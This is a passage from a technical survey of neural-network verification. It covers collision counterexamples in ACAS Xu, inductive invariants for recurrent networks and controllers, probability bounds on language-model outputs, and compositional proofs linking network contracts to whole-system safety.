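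The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four:

- A slow aircraft gets an advisory to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but can't get out of the way in time.
- An aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turns it back into that path.
- An aircraft flying at 964 feet per second collides with an intruder that starts 75 seconds from losing vertical separation.
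- An intruder flying at only 390 feet per second causes a collision after 159 seconds. Shortly before it, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the network's input is the cause.

The second case is especially worrying because the aircraft would have been safe without the system. Random simulation rarely finds such cases. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they were still losing vertical separation. Even 150 million simulations of encounters with vertical separation being lost produced no collisions in which an aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second.

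They also obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second or more, which took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The proof applies only to the system with rounded inputs, because rounding can change an advisory, but the collisions occur with the original networks. These networks are a compressed version of an early prototype, so the original table and later versions of ACAS Xu may not have the same faults.

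The earlier proofs did not rule out these collisions because they do not cover what happens after an advisory. Property 3, for example, requires the network to advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead, at most 1,800 feet away and approaching. At the speeds in that property, the aircraft close the distance at about 1,940 feet per second and would meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft only about 25 feet sideways in that time. The network can therefore satisfy the property when it is too late to avoid a collision. Preventing a collision requires the system to give suitable advisories much earlier and keep giving them, which no property of a single run of the network can guarantee.

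### What the proofs assume

The benchmark properties the tools fully proved cover 1 to 20 seconds, and a system that is safe for that long may fail later. Guarantees for unlimited time usually need an inductive invariant. The backward analysis of ACAS Xu is an exception because it continues until no earlier states remain, so it covers encounters of any length.

Every proof also depends on the plant model, including its timing. The fourth competition tool, immrax, assumes that the controller responds continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under that assumption, the single pendulum violates its property, although the other three tools proved the property for the same network and pendulum. A proof about a real machine therefore needs evidence that the model's equations, delays and disturbances match the machine closely enough.

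All 12 benchmarks give the controller numerical measurements, such as distance and speed. None includes a camera. If one did, the proof would have to cover how images depend on the state of the world.

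## Can loop invariants be found for recurrent networks, text generation and learned controllers?

Inductive invariants work only in restricted settings. Researchers have found them for recurrent networks with a handful of memory units and have checked them for controllers of systems with a few state variables. No comparable method works yet for large language models, and existing proofs about these models cover short responses to single prompts.

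### What an invariant has to do

A safety proof that uses an inductive invariant has three parts:

- Every starting state satisfies the invariant.
- If a state satisfies the invariant, so does every state that can follow it.
- No unsafe state satisfies the invariant.

The following unit keeps one number, h, from step to step. It starts at h(0) = 0 and reads a new input x between 0 and 1 each time:

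h(t+1) = ReLU(0.5·h(t) + x)

The condition "h is at most 2" is an inductive invariant, because if h is at most 2, then 0.5·h + x is at most 1 + 1 = 2. The condition "h is at most 1.5" holds for the first two steps, when h can reach 1 and then 1.5, but the third step can bring h to 1.75. A verifier can rule it out as an inductive invariant by checking a single step, because h = 1.5 satisfies the condition and x = 1 then leads to 1.75.

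A condition can also hold at every step without being inductive. For example, h never equals 3, but "h is not 3" fails the second test because a step from h = 4 with x = 1 would give h = 3. The usual remedy is to prove a stronger condition that is inductive, in this case that h is at most 2.

The alternative is unrolling, which copies the network once for each step and treats the copies as one long feedforward network. A proof about 20 steps needs 20 copies and doesn't apply to step 21. Long sequences soon produce networks too large to verify.

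Finding an invariant is usually harder than checking one. Program loops often contain hints:

```
i := 0
while i < 10 do i := i + 1
```

If a loop counts up from i = 0 and its guard is i < 10, a software verifier can try "i is between 0 and 10", which is a correct invariant. A trained network has no guards or variable names to suggest which combinations of hidden values matter. Finding invariants is undecidable in general, even for programs, so tools often search only for conditions that fit a fixed template.

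### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and stores some of its values in memory units for the next step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) used a template that bounds each memory unit's value between two straight lines that start at zero. For the unit above, the upper bound is h(t) ≤ α·t.

Their tool turns the recurrent network into a feedforward one. Each memory unit becomes an input that can take any value the invariant allows, and one extra input represents time t. Ordinary verification queries can then check whether a step preserves the invariant and whether the invariant implies the desired property. The network grows by only one input, however long the sequence is. The tool loosens the lines if a step breaks the invariant and tightens them if the invariant is too weak to prove the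 property.

The smallest α that works for the unit above is 1, which gives h(t) ≤ t. This invariant is correct, but after 20 steps it allows h to be as large as 20, although h never exceeds 2. The template has no constant term, so it can't express "h is at most 2".

The search gets harder when memory units feed one another. Suppose x came from a second memory unit, and the tool had to raise that unit's upper bound from 1 to 1.5. The bound h ≤ 2 would then no longer be inductive, and the tool would have to raise it to 3. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer program to choose all the bounds in a layer together.

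They tested the method on six networks that identify speakers. Each has about 220 units, but only one or two layers have memory, with 2, 4 or 8 memory units. For each query, the tool tried to prove that changing the input by at most 0.01 could not make the second-best speaker overtake the best one, over sequences of 2 to 20 steps. It succeeded for 1,919 of 2,850 queries (67%) and was inconclusive for the other 931. The median time over all queries was about five seconds. The tool proved fewer properties for longer sequences because the straight lines keep rising while the real values mostly do not, as in the example.

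On a smaller network, the tool settled a query about 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had no answer after 24 hours. The comparison favours invariants for long sequences, but the original input in each query stayed the same at every step, unlike real speech.

Newer verifiers also accept recurrent networks. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce descriptions of α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT, which all list recurrent networks as supported. But each competition query has a fixed number of inputs, so it covers sequences of only one length.

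### Replacing the network with an automaton

No algorithm can determine, for every recurrent network, whether it accepts at least one sequence when sequences can be any length. Bollig devotes a section to this result, the undecidability of the emptiness problem. A verifier for these networks must therefore sometimes fail to answer, handle only some networks, or give a weaker guarantee.

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) accept a weaker guarantee in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They replace the network with a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that moves between them as it reads each symbol. An algorithm can check the automaton on sequences of every length because there are only finitely many states to examine.

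The method learns the automaton by asking the network whether it accepts particular sequences. It then checks the automaton against the specification:

1. If the automaton accepts a forbidden sequence, the method runs the network on that sequence. If the network accepts it too, the method has found a real counterexample. Otherwise it uses the sequence to correct the automaton.
2. If the automaton accepts no forbidden sequence, the method tests on random sequences whether the automaton accepts everything the network accepts. If the test finds a difference, the method corrects the automaton and starts again. If not, it reports that the property holds.

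This loop resembles CEGAR, but nothing proves that the automaton covers all the network's behaviour. With the settings in the experiments, "property holds" means, with at least 99.95% confidence, that a random sequence has less than a 0.05% chance of violating the property. Long sequences are exponentially rarer than short ones in the sampling distribution, so the guarantee is weakest for long sequences, where an invariant would be most useful.

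Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested 30 networks against 138 specifications. The networks had up to 600 hidden values per layer and read sequences over a five-letter alphabet.

| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average length of counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences only | 122 | 92 s | 111 |
| Learn an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 |
| Learn and check together | 109 | 21 s | 11 |

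Random testing found the most violations, but the combined method was faster and gave much shorter counterexamples. The automaton also helps to generalise from these counterexamples. One was the sequence a, b, c, e, e, whose first four letters formed a loop in the automaton. The network made the same mistake however many times the team repeated those four letters, from 1 to 100. The team found repeating errors of this kind for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. The method is good at finding faults in recurrent networks, but it cannot prove that a network has none.

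### Text generation as a loop

A language model also runs in a loop. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the program picks an end token or reaches a length limit. The state of the loop is the whole text, so it grows with every step.

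An invariant for this loop would be a condition on the text, such as "it contains no private email address". In exact arithmetic, the softmax function that produces the probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so a program that picks tokens randomly has some chance of picking any token that would break the condition. Almost no interesting condition is therefore inductive for such a program, and it is more useful to ask how likely a violation is. A program that always picks the most probable token avoids this problem, but a proof would then have to establish which token is most probable for every text that satisfies the invariant.

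Text length causes a more basic difficulty. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that verifying transformers, the type of network behind large language models, is undecidable. The problem is NP-complete for feedforward networks because they have a fixed number of inputs, whereas a transformer can read a text of any length. Limiting the length makes the number of texts finite, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens still allows 10^80 responses of 16 tokens.

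Jiang and colleagues verify small programs instead. They use C-RASP, a language that other researchers designed to describe what transformers can compute. Its main operation counts how many earlier positions in a text meet a condition. To check that square brackets match, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. The brackets match if the closing count never exceeds the opening count and the two are equal at the end. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and pass them to Kind 2, an existing verifier that uses SMT solvers. Kind 2 tries to prove that a given property holds for texts of every length.

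One test was to find a small program that accepts exactly the same strings as a given program. Such a program was found and proved equivalent for 15 of 18 sets of strings, and the proofs took 10 to 91 seconds in total for each of those sets. This is close to ordinary software verification, because the programs have counters with a known meaning.

However, the programs come from a search over examples, not from a trained transformer, so a proof about one doesn't apply to any particular language model. Existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealised transformers, and Jiang and colleagues know of no work that trains a transformer so that a C-RASP program can be extracted from it.

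### Bounding the probability of a bad response

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that works directly with large language models. The tool takes one prompt and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the response meets a condition. A separate program, such as a toxicity classifier, decides whether a finished response meets it.

BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. At each step it takes the most probable response it has not yet processed. If that response is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all the next tokens. If it is finished, the separate program classifies it. Suppose BEAVER has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.54 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.3. The remaining 0.16 is unclassified, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.54 and 0.7.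 These bounds are sound whenever the search stops. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the method as branch and bound, with unfinished responses in place of undecided units.

BEAVER tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task. Each prompt put a request from a safety benchmark into a context meant to provoke a bad response. The table counts a prompt as safe if BEAVER proved that the model gives an acceptable response at least 90% of the time, and as risky if BEAVER proved that it does not.

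| Model | Secure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. BEAVER settled more prompts than a method that samples whole responses and adds up their probabilities, because that method gains no new information from repeated samples. The difference was largest on toxicity, where BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky.

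Responses were limited to 32 tokens, or 16 in a third test about leaked email addresses. BEAVER is a form of unrolling, and its tree grows quickly with the length of the response. Wadhwa and colleagues name longer responses as the next step. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, they sample the reasoning and bound only the answer. In a test with two such models, the reasoning often contained draft code that passed the security check. BEAVER still proved the final answer risky for 22% of these drafts from one model and 49% from the other.

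The bounds also depend on the program used to evaluate the responses. A proof that a response is unlikely to be toxic shows only that a particular classifier is unlikely to label it toxic.

### Enforcing a condition

Constrained decoding makes a condition hold without proving anything about the model. At each step, the program that picks the tokens removes every token that would break the condition, then picks from the rest. For example, to keep closing brackets from outnumbering opening ones, it counts both and removes any token that would push the closing count above the opening count. The condition is then an inductive invariant of the generation loop, whatever the model's weights are, and proving this only requires reasoning about a short piece of ordinary code.

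Constraining the model's output works for conditions that a program can check on unfinished text, such as bracket matching and data formats. Whether code is secure, however, is undecidable in general. The guarantee also disappears if someone runs the model without the constraint, which anyone can do when the weights are public.

For large language models, one method gives sound probability bounds for short responses to individual prompts, and another enforces conditions on the form of the output. Neither proves that the trained model itself meets a condition on every prompt or in responses of any length.

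### Controllers and their plants

A feedforward controller has no memory, so only the plant it controls carries state from one step to the next. An invariant can be a condition on a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed, even if the controller has thousands of hidden units. Engineers have long used two kinds of function to find such conditions.

A barrier certificate is a function B of the plant's state. B is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step leads from a state where B is at most 0 to one where B is positive. The states where B is at most 0 therefore form an inductive invariant.

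A Lyapunov function V is 0 at a target state and positive everywhere else, and its value falls with every step until the system reaches the target. Engineers use it to show that a system settles down. It also provides invariants, because if V starts at or below c, it never rises above c. For the vehicle in the previous section, which halved its distance from a wall every second, that distance is a Lyapunov function, so the vehicle never gets farther from the wall than where it started.

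A tool that checks this kind of invariant has to reason about the network and the plant together. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) explains that SMT solvers can express the whole problem but can't handle large networks, while network verifiers may not support the plant's equations, especially if those equations include an unpredictable disturbance.

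Zhou and Tripakis split the check in two with a condition they call a bridge, which relates the plant's states to the controller's outputs. Their algorithm cuts the invariant into pieces, and a network verifier computes the range of the controller's outputs for each piece. An SMT solver then checks whether the plant stays within the invariant for every state and output in that piece. If the check fails and the algorithm finds no real counterexample, it cuts the invariant into smaller pieces.

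The toy vehicle shows how this works. Each second, its position x1 changes to x1 − y/4, where y is the network's output. Suppose that x1 now measures the distance to a line 0.1 metres in front of the wall, so the vehicle is safe as long as x1 is at least −0.1. The proposed invariant is that x1 lies between −0.1 and 1. With the invariant in one piece, y ranges from 0 to 2, and the computed position could be as low as −0.6. Four pieces are enough:

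| x1 | Network output y | Computed next x1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0 | 0 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 1.2 to 2 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

Every range in the last column lies within the invariant, so the vehicle always stays safe. The calculation still treats position and output as independent within each piece, but the resulting error can't build up as it did in the finite-horizon analysis, because each check starts again from the invariant.

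If the safe limit were exactly 0, the algorithm would never finish, because a piece from 0 to b always allows a next position of −b/2, however small b is. Zhou and Tripakis prove that a suitable bridge exists whenever the invariant is inductive, but they don't guarantee that their algorithm finds it.

In Zhou and Tripakis's case study, a controller moves a point around a plane, and an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1 scales each movement. The nine controllers ranged from two layers of 32 units to two layers of 1,024. Given the whole problem at once, the SMT solver Z3 succeeded for three of them, in 40 seconds to 50 minutes, and timed out after an hour on the other six. The divided check took at most 5.2 seconds for any controller. However, Zhou and Tripakis supplied the invariant themselves and left finding it automatically to future work.

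### Training the certificate

One way to find an invariant is to train a second network to compute the barrier certificate or Lyapunov function. Training only tests the conditions on sample states, so the procedure alternates between training and proof:

1. Train the certificate, and often the controller with it, to satisfy the conditions on a sample of states.
2. Use a verifier to check the conditions on every state in the region.
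3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, add it to the sample and train again.

This loop can change the controller as well as the proof, much as training for verifiability changes an ordinary network. It can also go on indefinitely, because each repair may create a new violation elsewhere.

Lyapunov functions are particularly hard to verify near the target, where they fall more and more slowly. In the vehicle example, V falls by x1/2 per step, so when x1 is close to 0, even a slightly loose bound can't show that V falls. Verifiers therefore often leave out a small region around the target, and the proof shows only that the system reaches that region.

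The 2025 competition included two benchmarks with networks that certify controllers, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU.

### Does the state have to be small, or to have a known meaning?

Invariants have worked best for controllers, whose plants have few state variables, each with a known meaning. Having few variables makes an invariant easier to check. An algorithm can divide a two-dimensional state space into many pieces, but halving the range of each of 100 memory units already gives 2^100 pieces. Knowing what the variables mean makes an invariant easier to guess, because a person can, for instance, draw a region that avoids an obstacle.

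Nobody knew what the speaker networks' memory units represented, yet a search over straight lines was enough for two thirds of the queries. This suggests that knowing what the units mean isn't essential when the state is small. The C-RASP programs suggest that the state doesn't always have to be small either, since their counters can grow without limit. But these programs are written in a language designed for analysis, and a trained network's memory has no such structure.

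A fairer test would use controllers for plants with hundreds of well-understood variables, such as power grids. An invariant for a plant of that size would probably have to be built from invariants for its parts. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives rules for combining Lyapunov functions in this way, but leaves practical tools to future work.

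## Can a proof be assembled from proofs about the parts?

Compositional proof works only in restricted settings. It works best when a whole network is one component of a larger system and a network verifier can prove the properties that the other components need from the network. Dividing the proof inside a network saves memory but loses precision. For networks that interpret camera images, the most detailed case study measures how often the network is wrong, because there is no contract that could be proved.

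### The assume-guarantee rule

In its simplest form, the rule is that if one component satisfies property P as long as assumption A holds, and the rest of the system guarantees A, then the whole system satisfies P. Capucci and Myers trace the method to Amir Pnueli, who formulated it for model checking, which automatically examines every state a system can reach.

Suppose a program finds the largest of 1,000 numbers, each at most 10, by calling the three-line program from the first section 999 times. Each call has two paths, so the whole program has up to 2^999 paths. The three-line program's contract is that if both inputs are at most 10, the result is too. A verifier proves this once, by checking two paths. At each call, it only has to confirm that the inputs are at most 10, which follows from the whole program's precondition or from the contract of an earlier call. The proof is short because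 the contract leaves out everything else about the three-line program, including which of the two numbers it returns.

Two components can also depend on each other. A controller may be safe only for certain sensor readings, while those readings depend on its earlier commands. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) explain in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* that a circular argument, in which the proof for each component assumes the other behaves correctly, needs an induction, for example over time, to be sound. They call choosing the assumptions the main challenge and say that people usually have to do it by hand.

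### Cutting the toy network in two

The natural place to cut the toy network is after its hidden layer. The first part computes the two ReLU outputs, r1 and r2, and the second part adds them. To prove y ≤ 2.5, we need an assumption about r1 and r2 that the first part guarantees and that implies their sum is at most 2.5.

The obvious assumption is the box from interval analysis, with r1 and r2 each between 0 and 2. The first part guarantees this box but, as before, the box only proves y ≤ 4. No smaller box would be correct, because each output can reach 2 on its own. The weakest assumption that works is r1 + r2 ≤ 2.5, which restates the original property. Any other assumption that suffices for the second part must imply this one, so the first part's proof is as hard as the whole query.

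A caller usually needs to know little about what happens inside a function, but when a proof splits a network between layers, the relations between the values at the split can matter as much as their ranges.

### CoVeNN: saving memory with box assumptions

Duong, Shriver and colleagues nevertheless use boxes of this kind in CoVeNN, a tool presented in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, mainly to save memory. Leading verifiers store bounds for the whole network on a GPU. In their tests on a 24-gigabyte GPU, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could handle image classifiers with nine residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) but ran out of memory with twelve.

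CoVeNN gives an existing verifier one piece of the network at a time. Its rules favour cuts that fall between layers, late in the network, and where few values cross. They also make each piece as large as the verifier can handle. In the main tests, CoVeNN used at most three pieces.

The team's worked example has two values at the cut. For the first, n, CoVeNN finds a range in four steps:

1. The verifier computes bounds on n of −5 and 5. These are correct but too loose to prove the property on the second piece.
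2. CoVeNN searches for inputs that make n as small or as large as possible and finds values from −2 to 2. The true range must be at least this wide.
3. It tries a range in between, from −3 to 3. The verifier can't prove n ≥ −3, but it does prove that n + 3 is at least −1.
4. This means n ≥ −4, and the same calculation gives n ≤ 4. The new range is therefore proven.

The other value's range shrinks from ±10 to ±7 in the same way, and the two ranges together are enough to prove the property. In a large network, CoVeNN tightens only the widest ranges in each round. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* reports that 128 ranges per round worked best, because 64 gave too little improvement and 256 often took too long.

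The tests used 20 robustness properties for each of seven networks. The VAE networks compress an image and then reconstruct it, and the ResNets are classifiers. The table shows how many properties each tool proved within an hour.

| Network | Layers | NeuralSAT | α,β-CROWN | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 4 |
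| VAE, wide | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 17 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Total of 140 | | 14 | 11 | 45 | 95 | 59 |

On ResNet6, the only classifier that the ordinary verifiers could fit into memory, CoVeNN proved no more properties than they did. Its advantage on the larger classifiers therefore seems to come from using less memory rather than from making the proofs easier. The size of that advantage also reflects the choice of tests, since the team deliberately looked for networks that existing tools could not handle.

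CoVeNN's box assumptions are much weaker than a function's contract because they apply only to the set of inputs in one query, whereas a contract applies to every caller. CoVeNN also returns only "proved" or "unknown", so it never finds a counterexample. With the toy network cut after its hidden layer, refinement could continue forever without proving the property, because even the tightest box allows y = 4. The method succeeds when a property holds by a wide enough margin to make up for the precision lost by using boxes.

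### Finding the parts after training

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm that a trained network's weights implement. When they succeed, a proof can use what they learned about the purpose of the network's parts. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 small transformers that had learned to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

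Each transformer has a single attention head, which mixes information from the four numbers according to weights it computes. The team found that the head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number with the most weight to the output. A proof can treat the weighting and the copying separately. The aim is to prove a lower bound on the transformer's accuracy over all possible inputs, a much broader claim than local robustness.

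| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the transformer on every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without a correction for shared variables | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It relies on the fact that if one of these transformers answers correctly on all the simple sequences that can be made from a longer mixture, it also answers correctly on the mixture.

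The third proof takes the worst case for each part separately. Two worst cases may require different values for the same input number, and no real sequence can have both. The correction moves the average effect of the shared number into one part, so this mismatch can affect less of the total. Without the correction, the proven accuracy is halved.

Errors that the explanation doesn't cover cause a similar problem. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the weight matrices separately, each simplification left a small error. A proof that assumed these errors combine in the worst possible way overestimated the total error by orders of magnitude, and its accuracy bound was useless. The box assumption on the toy network fails for the same reason, since it allows both outputs to be 2 at once.

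Several follow-ups have extended the method:

- Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier explanations of such networks gave no useful bound, so the attempt at a proof exposed gaps in them.
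- *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the ReLU layer in networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Earlier studies had left this layer unexplained or had simply listed what it does for every input.
- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check claims about small circuits, such as whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a stated range. Attempts to discover suitable circuits in trained models failed, so the work turned to building circuits that a solver can check.

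People had to write the early proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a crosscoder could supply them instead. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the values in many layers as combinations of one shared set of features. In such a proof, the error bound after each layer is the previous bound times the most that the layer can amplify an error, plus a new error. If each layer can double the existing error and adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10. With current crosscoders, the bounds can be informative for a single layer, but they are too loose to mean anything for a whole language model.

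### The network as one component

A verification query already has the form of a contract, with the precondition as the assumption and the postcondition as the guarantee. If the rest of the system needs only that guarantee, there is no reason to divide the network into parts. The divided check of controllers in the previous section worked this way.

Păsăreanu and colleagues derived contracts for ACAS Xu from examples. They started with about 2.7 million inputs, grouped nearby inputs that had the same correct advisory, and used Reluplex to check whether the network gives that advisory throughout the surrounding region. They proved 125 regions completely safe. In another 52, they proved that the network never gives particular wrong advisories. Under one contract, the network advises "clear of conflict" for every input within a total distance of 0.28 from the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33).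 These contracts take the sensor measurements as given, so they don't cover perception.

### Three lemmas and the embedding gap

The five numbers in that contract are rescaled values rather than feet, radians or feet per second. A requirement about collisions uses physical quantities, but a network takes as input a list of numbers that other code has prepared. Researchers call the difference between these two descriptions the embedding gap.

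A proof can close the gap with three lemmas. In earlier sections, the toy network drove a vehicle towards a wall. Here the vehicle starts up to 10 metres from the wall. The software sets x1 to d/10, where d is the distance to the wall, and x2 to 0, and then moves the vehicle 2.5·y metres towards the wall.

1. **Conversion:** if d is between 0 and 10, then x1 is between 0 and 1, and x2 = 0.
2. **Network:** for all such inputs, y is between 0 and 2·x1.
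3. **Rest of the system:** if y is between 0 and 2·x1, the vehicle moves at most 5·x1 metres, which is half its distance from the wall. The new distance is therefore still between 0 and 10.

Only the second lemma is about the trained weights, and a network verifier can prove it. The third lemma proves the condition that the first one assumes, so the vehicle stays safe forever.

If the sensor reported feet instead of metres, a distance of 10 metres would give x1 ≈ 3.3. The network lemma would still be true, but it would no longer apply to the vehicle. A typical network verifier can't detect this mistake, because it handles the inputs only as numbers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers verify each such conversion along with the components it connects, but the paper is a research agenda rather than a working tool.

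### Joining the proofs in Vehicle

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, connect proofs of this kind with a language called Vehicle. A developer writes the network's contract once. Vehicle translates it into a training objective, into queries for Marabou, and into definitions for a proof assistant, which is a program that checks each step of a proof a person writes. It now supports four of them: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The complete proof has two parts:

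ψ(N)

for all f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f)))

N is the network, ψ is its contract, S is the surrounding software, W is the physical world, and Φ is the requirement on the whole system. The first part is the network lemma. The second part covers everything else, including any unit conversion, and treats the network as an unknown function f that satisfies ψ.

The main example is a car that has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the wind speed changes by at most 1 unit, and the sensor's reading of the car's sideways position is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the latest reading s and the previous reading s′, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity. Its contract is that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the following holds:

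|c + 2·s − s′| < 1.25

When we put this into the equations of motion, the car's old position and velocity cancel out. Its next position is a sum of four terms, and the contract and the assumptions limit the size of each:

- twice the error in the latest reading, at most 0.5;
- the error in the previous reading, at most 0.25;
- the change in the wind, at most 1;
- the difference between c and s′ − 2·s, less than 1.25.

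The car therefore stays less than 3 units from the centre of the road. Its next reading is less than 3.25 units from the centre, so the contract applies again at the next step. This is the circular kind of argument described above, because the network's guarantee keeps the car in the region where the network's assumption holds.

Daggitt and colleagues proved the car's safety for unlimited time in all four proof assistants. They did the same in Rocq for a medical device whose state changes continuously, which they believe is the first proof of its kind in a general-purpose proof assistant. They know of only one earlier attempt at such a divided proof, which joined the two parts by hand on paper. The combined proof still depends on the network verifier's result for ψ.

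The car's maximum sensor error of 0.25 is an assumption in the model. The team neither proved nor measured it.

### When the network interprets images

A camera makes such an assumption much harder to justify. Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate this with a braking system that must stop a car within three seconds if the traffic light ahead is red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle requires the car to stop within three seconds after the network reports a red light. The network's contract requires it to give the same label to every image in certain regions around training images.

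Together, these contracts cover only pictures of red lights that fall inside a verified region. For other images, Păsăreanu and colleagues propose guards that run while the car is driving and trigger a fail-safe action. They don't verify a perception network for this example. Even if they did, the claim that every image in a region shows a red light would depend on the labels of nearby training images. Nobody has proved or measured how well the regions cover what a real camera sees.

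A developer can also start from the requirement on the whole system and derive what perception must guarantee. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) object in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that such contracts can't be used to determine how safe the system is when perception sometimes violates them.

Watson and colleagues therefore measured perception and used proof for the rest of the system. One of their two examples is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network from Boeing. It uses a camera image to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway and which way it is pointing. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into a finite number of states, then counted how often the network gave each estimate for images from each state. The results depended heavily on the light, with the estimated heading right for 91.25%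 of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

They then used these frequencies as probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the current state alone determines how likely each next state is. A scenario consists of 20 steps in one kind of light. For each scenario, a model checker computes the probability of every possible final state and of an error, meaning that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. Matrix multiplication combines these probabilities for any sequence of scenarios, without running the model checker again. The table gives the highest probability of an error when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

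| Light | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

Earlier work pooled all the images, which hid the fact that the system works fairly well in bright light and badly in the dark.

Another rule covers sequences of scenarios whose order is not known in advance. Every scenario must preserve the same condition on the probabilities of the aircraft's states, which works much like an inductive invariant. If each scenario then has an error probability of at most ε, the probability of an error in k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For example, if ε is 3%, the bound for ten scenarios is about 26%.

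The second example is a simulated race car that estimates its position from 21 laser measurements. From a similar starting condition, it fails with a probability of up to 6.9% on four right turns in a row and 33.8% on four left turns. The perception errors were measured on simulated data, and the model assumes that the type of track segment is always known.

In both examples, the proof covers only the calculation from the measured error rates. The Markov chain also assumes that, given the state, an error at one step doesn't make an error at the next step more likely. Camera images change little from one moment to the next, so a shadow that misleads the network once may mislead it for many steps. The real risk could then be higher than the calculated risk, even if every measured error rate is accurate.

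## Where do the properties that get verified come from?

Formal specification works only in restricted settings. Engineers can state precise requirements for a network whose inputs are physical quantities, such as distance and speed. For networks that interpret images or text, nobody can yet write down the full requirement, so researchers mostly prove that small changes to an input don't change the answer.

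### Why a trained network usually has no specification

A programmer writing code to find the larger of two numbers, a and b, knows in advance that the result should be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. A specification records these requirements separately from the code, so that a verifier can prove the code meets them.

Developers usually train a network because they have examples of correct answers but no general rule. A full specification for a pedestrian detector would say that the network reports a pedestrian exactly when the image contains one. This postcondition needs a formula over pixel values for "contains a pedestrian". If someone could write that formula, a program could evaluate it directly, and there would be little need to train a network. The ACAS Xu networks are an exception, because their developers already had a table of advice and wanted a smaller version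 of it.

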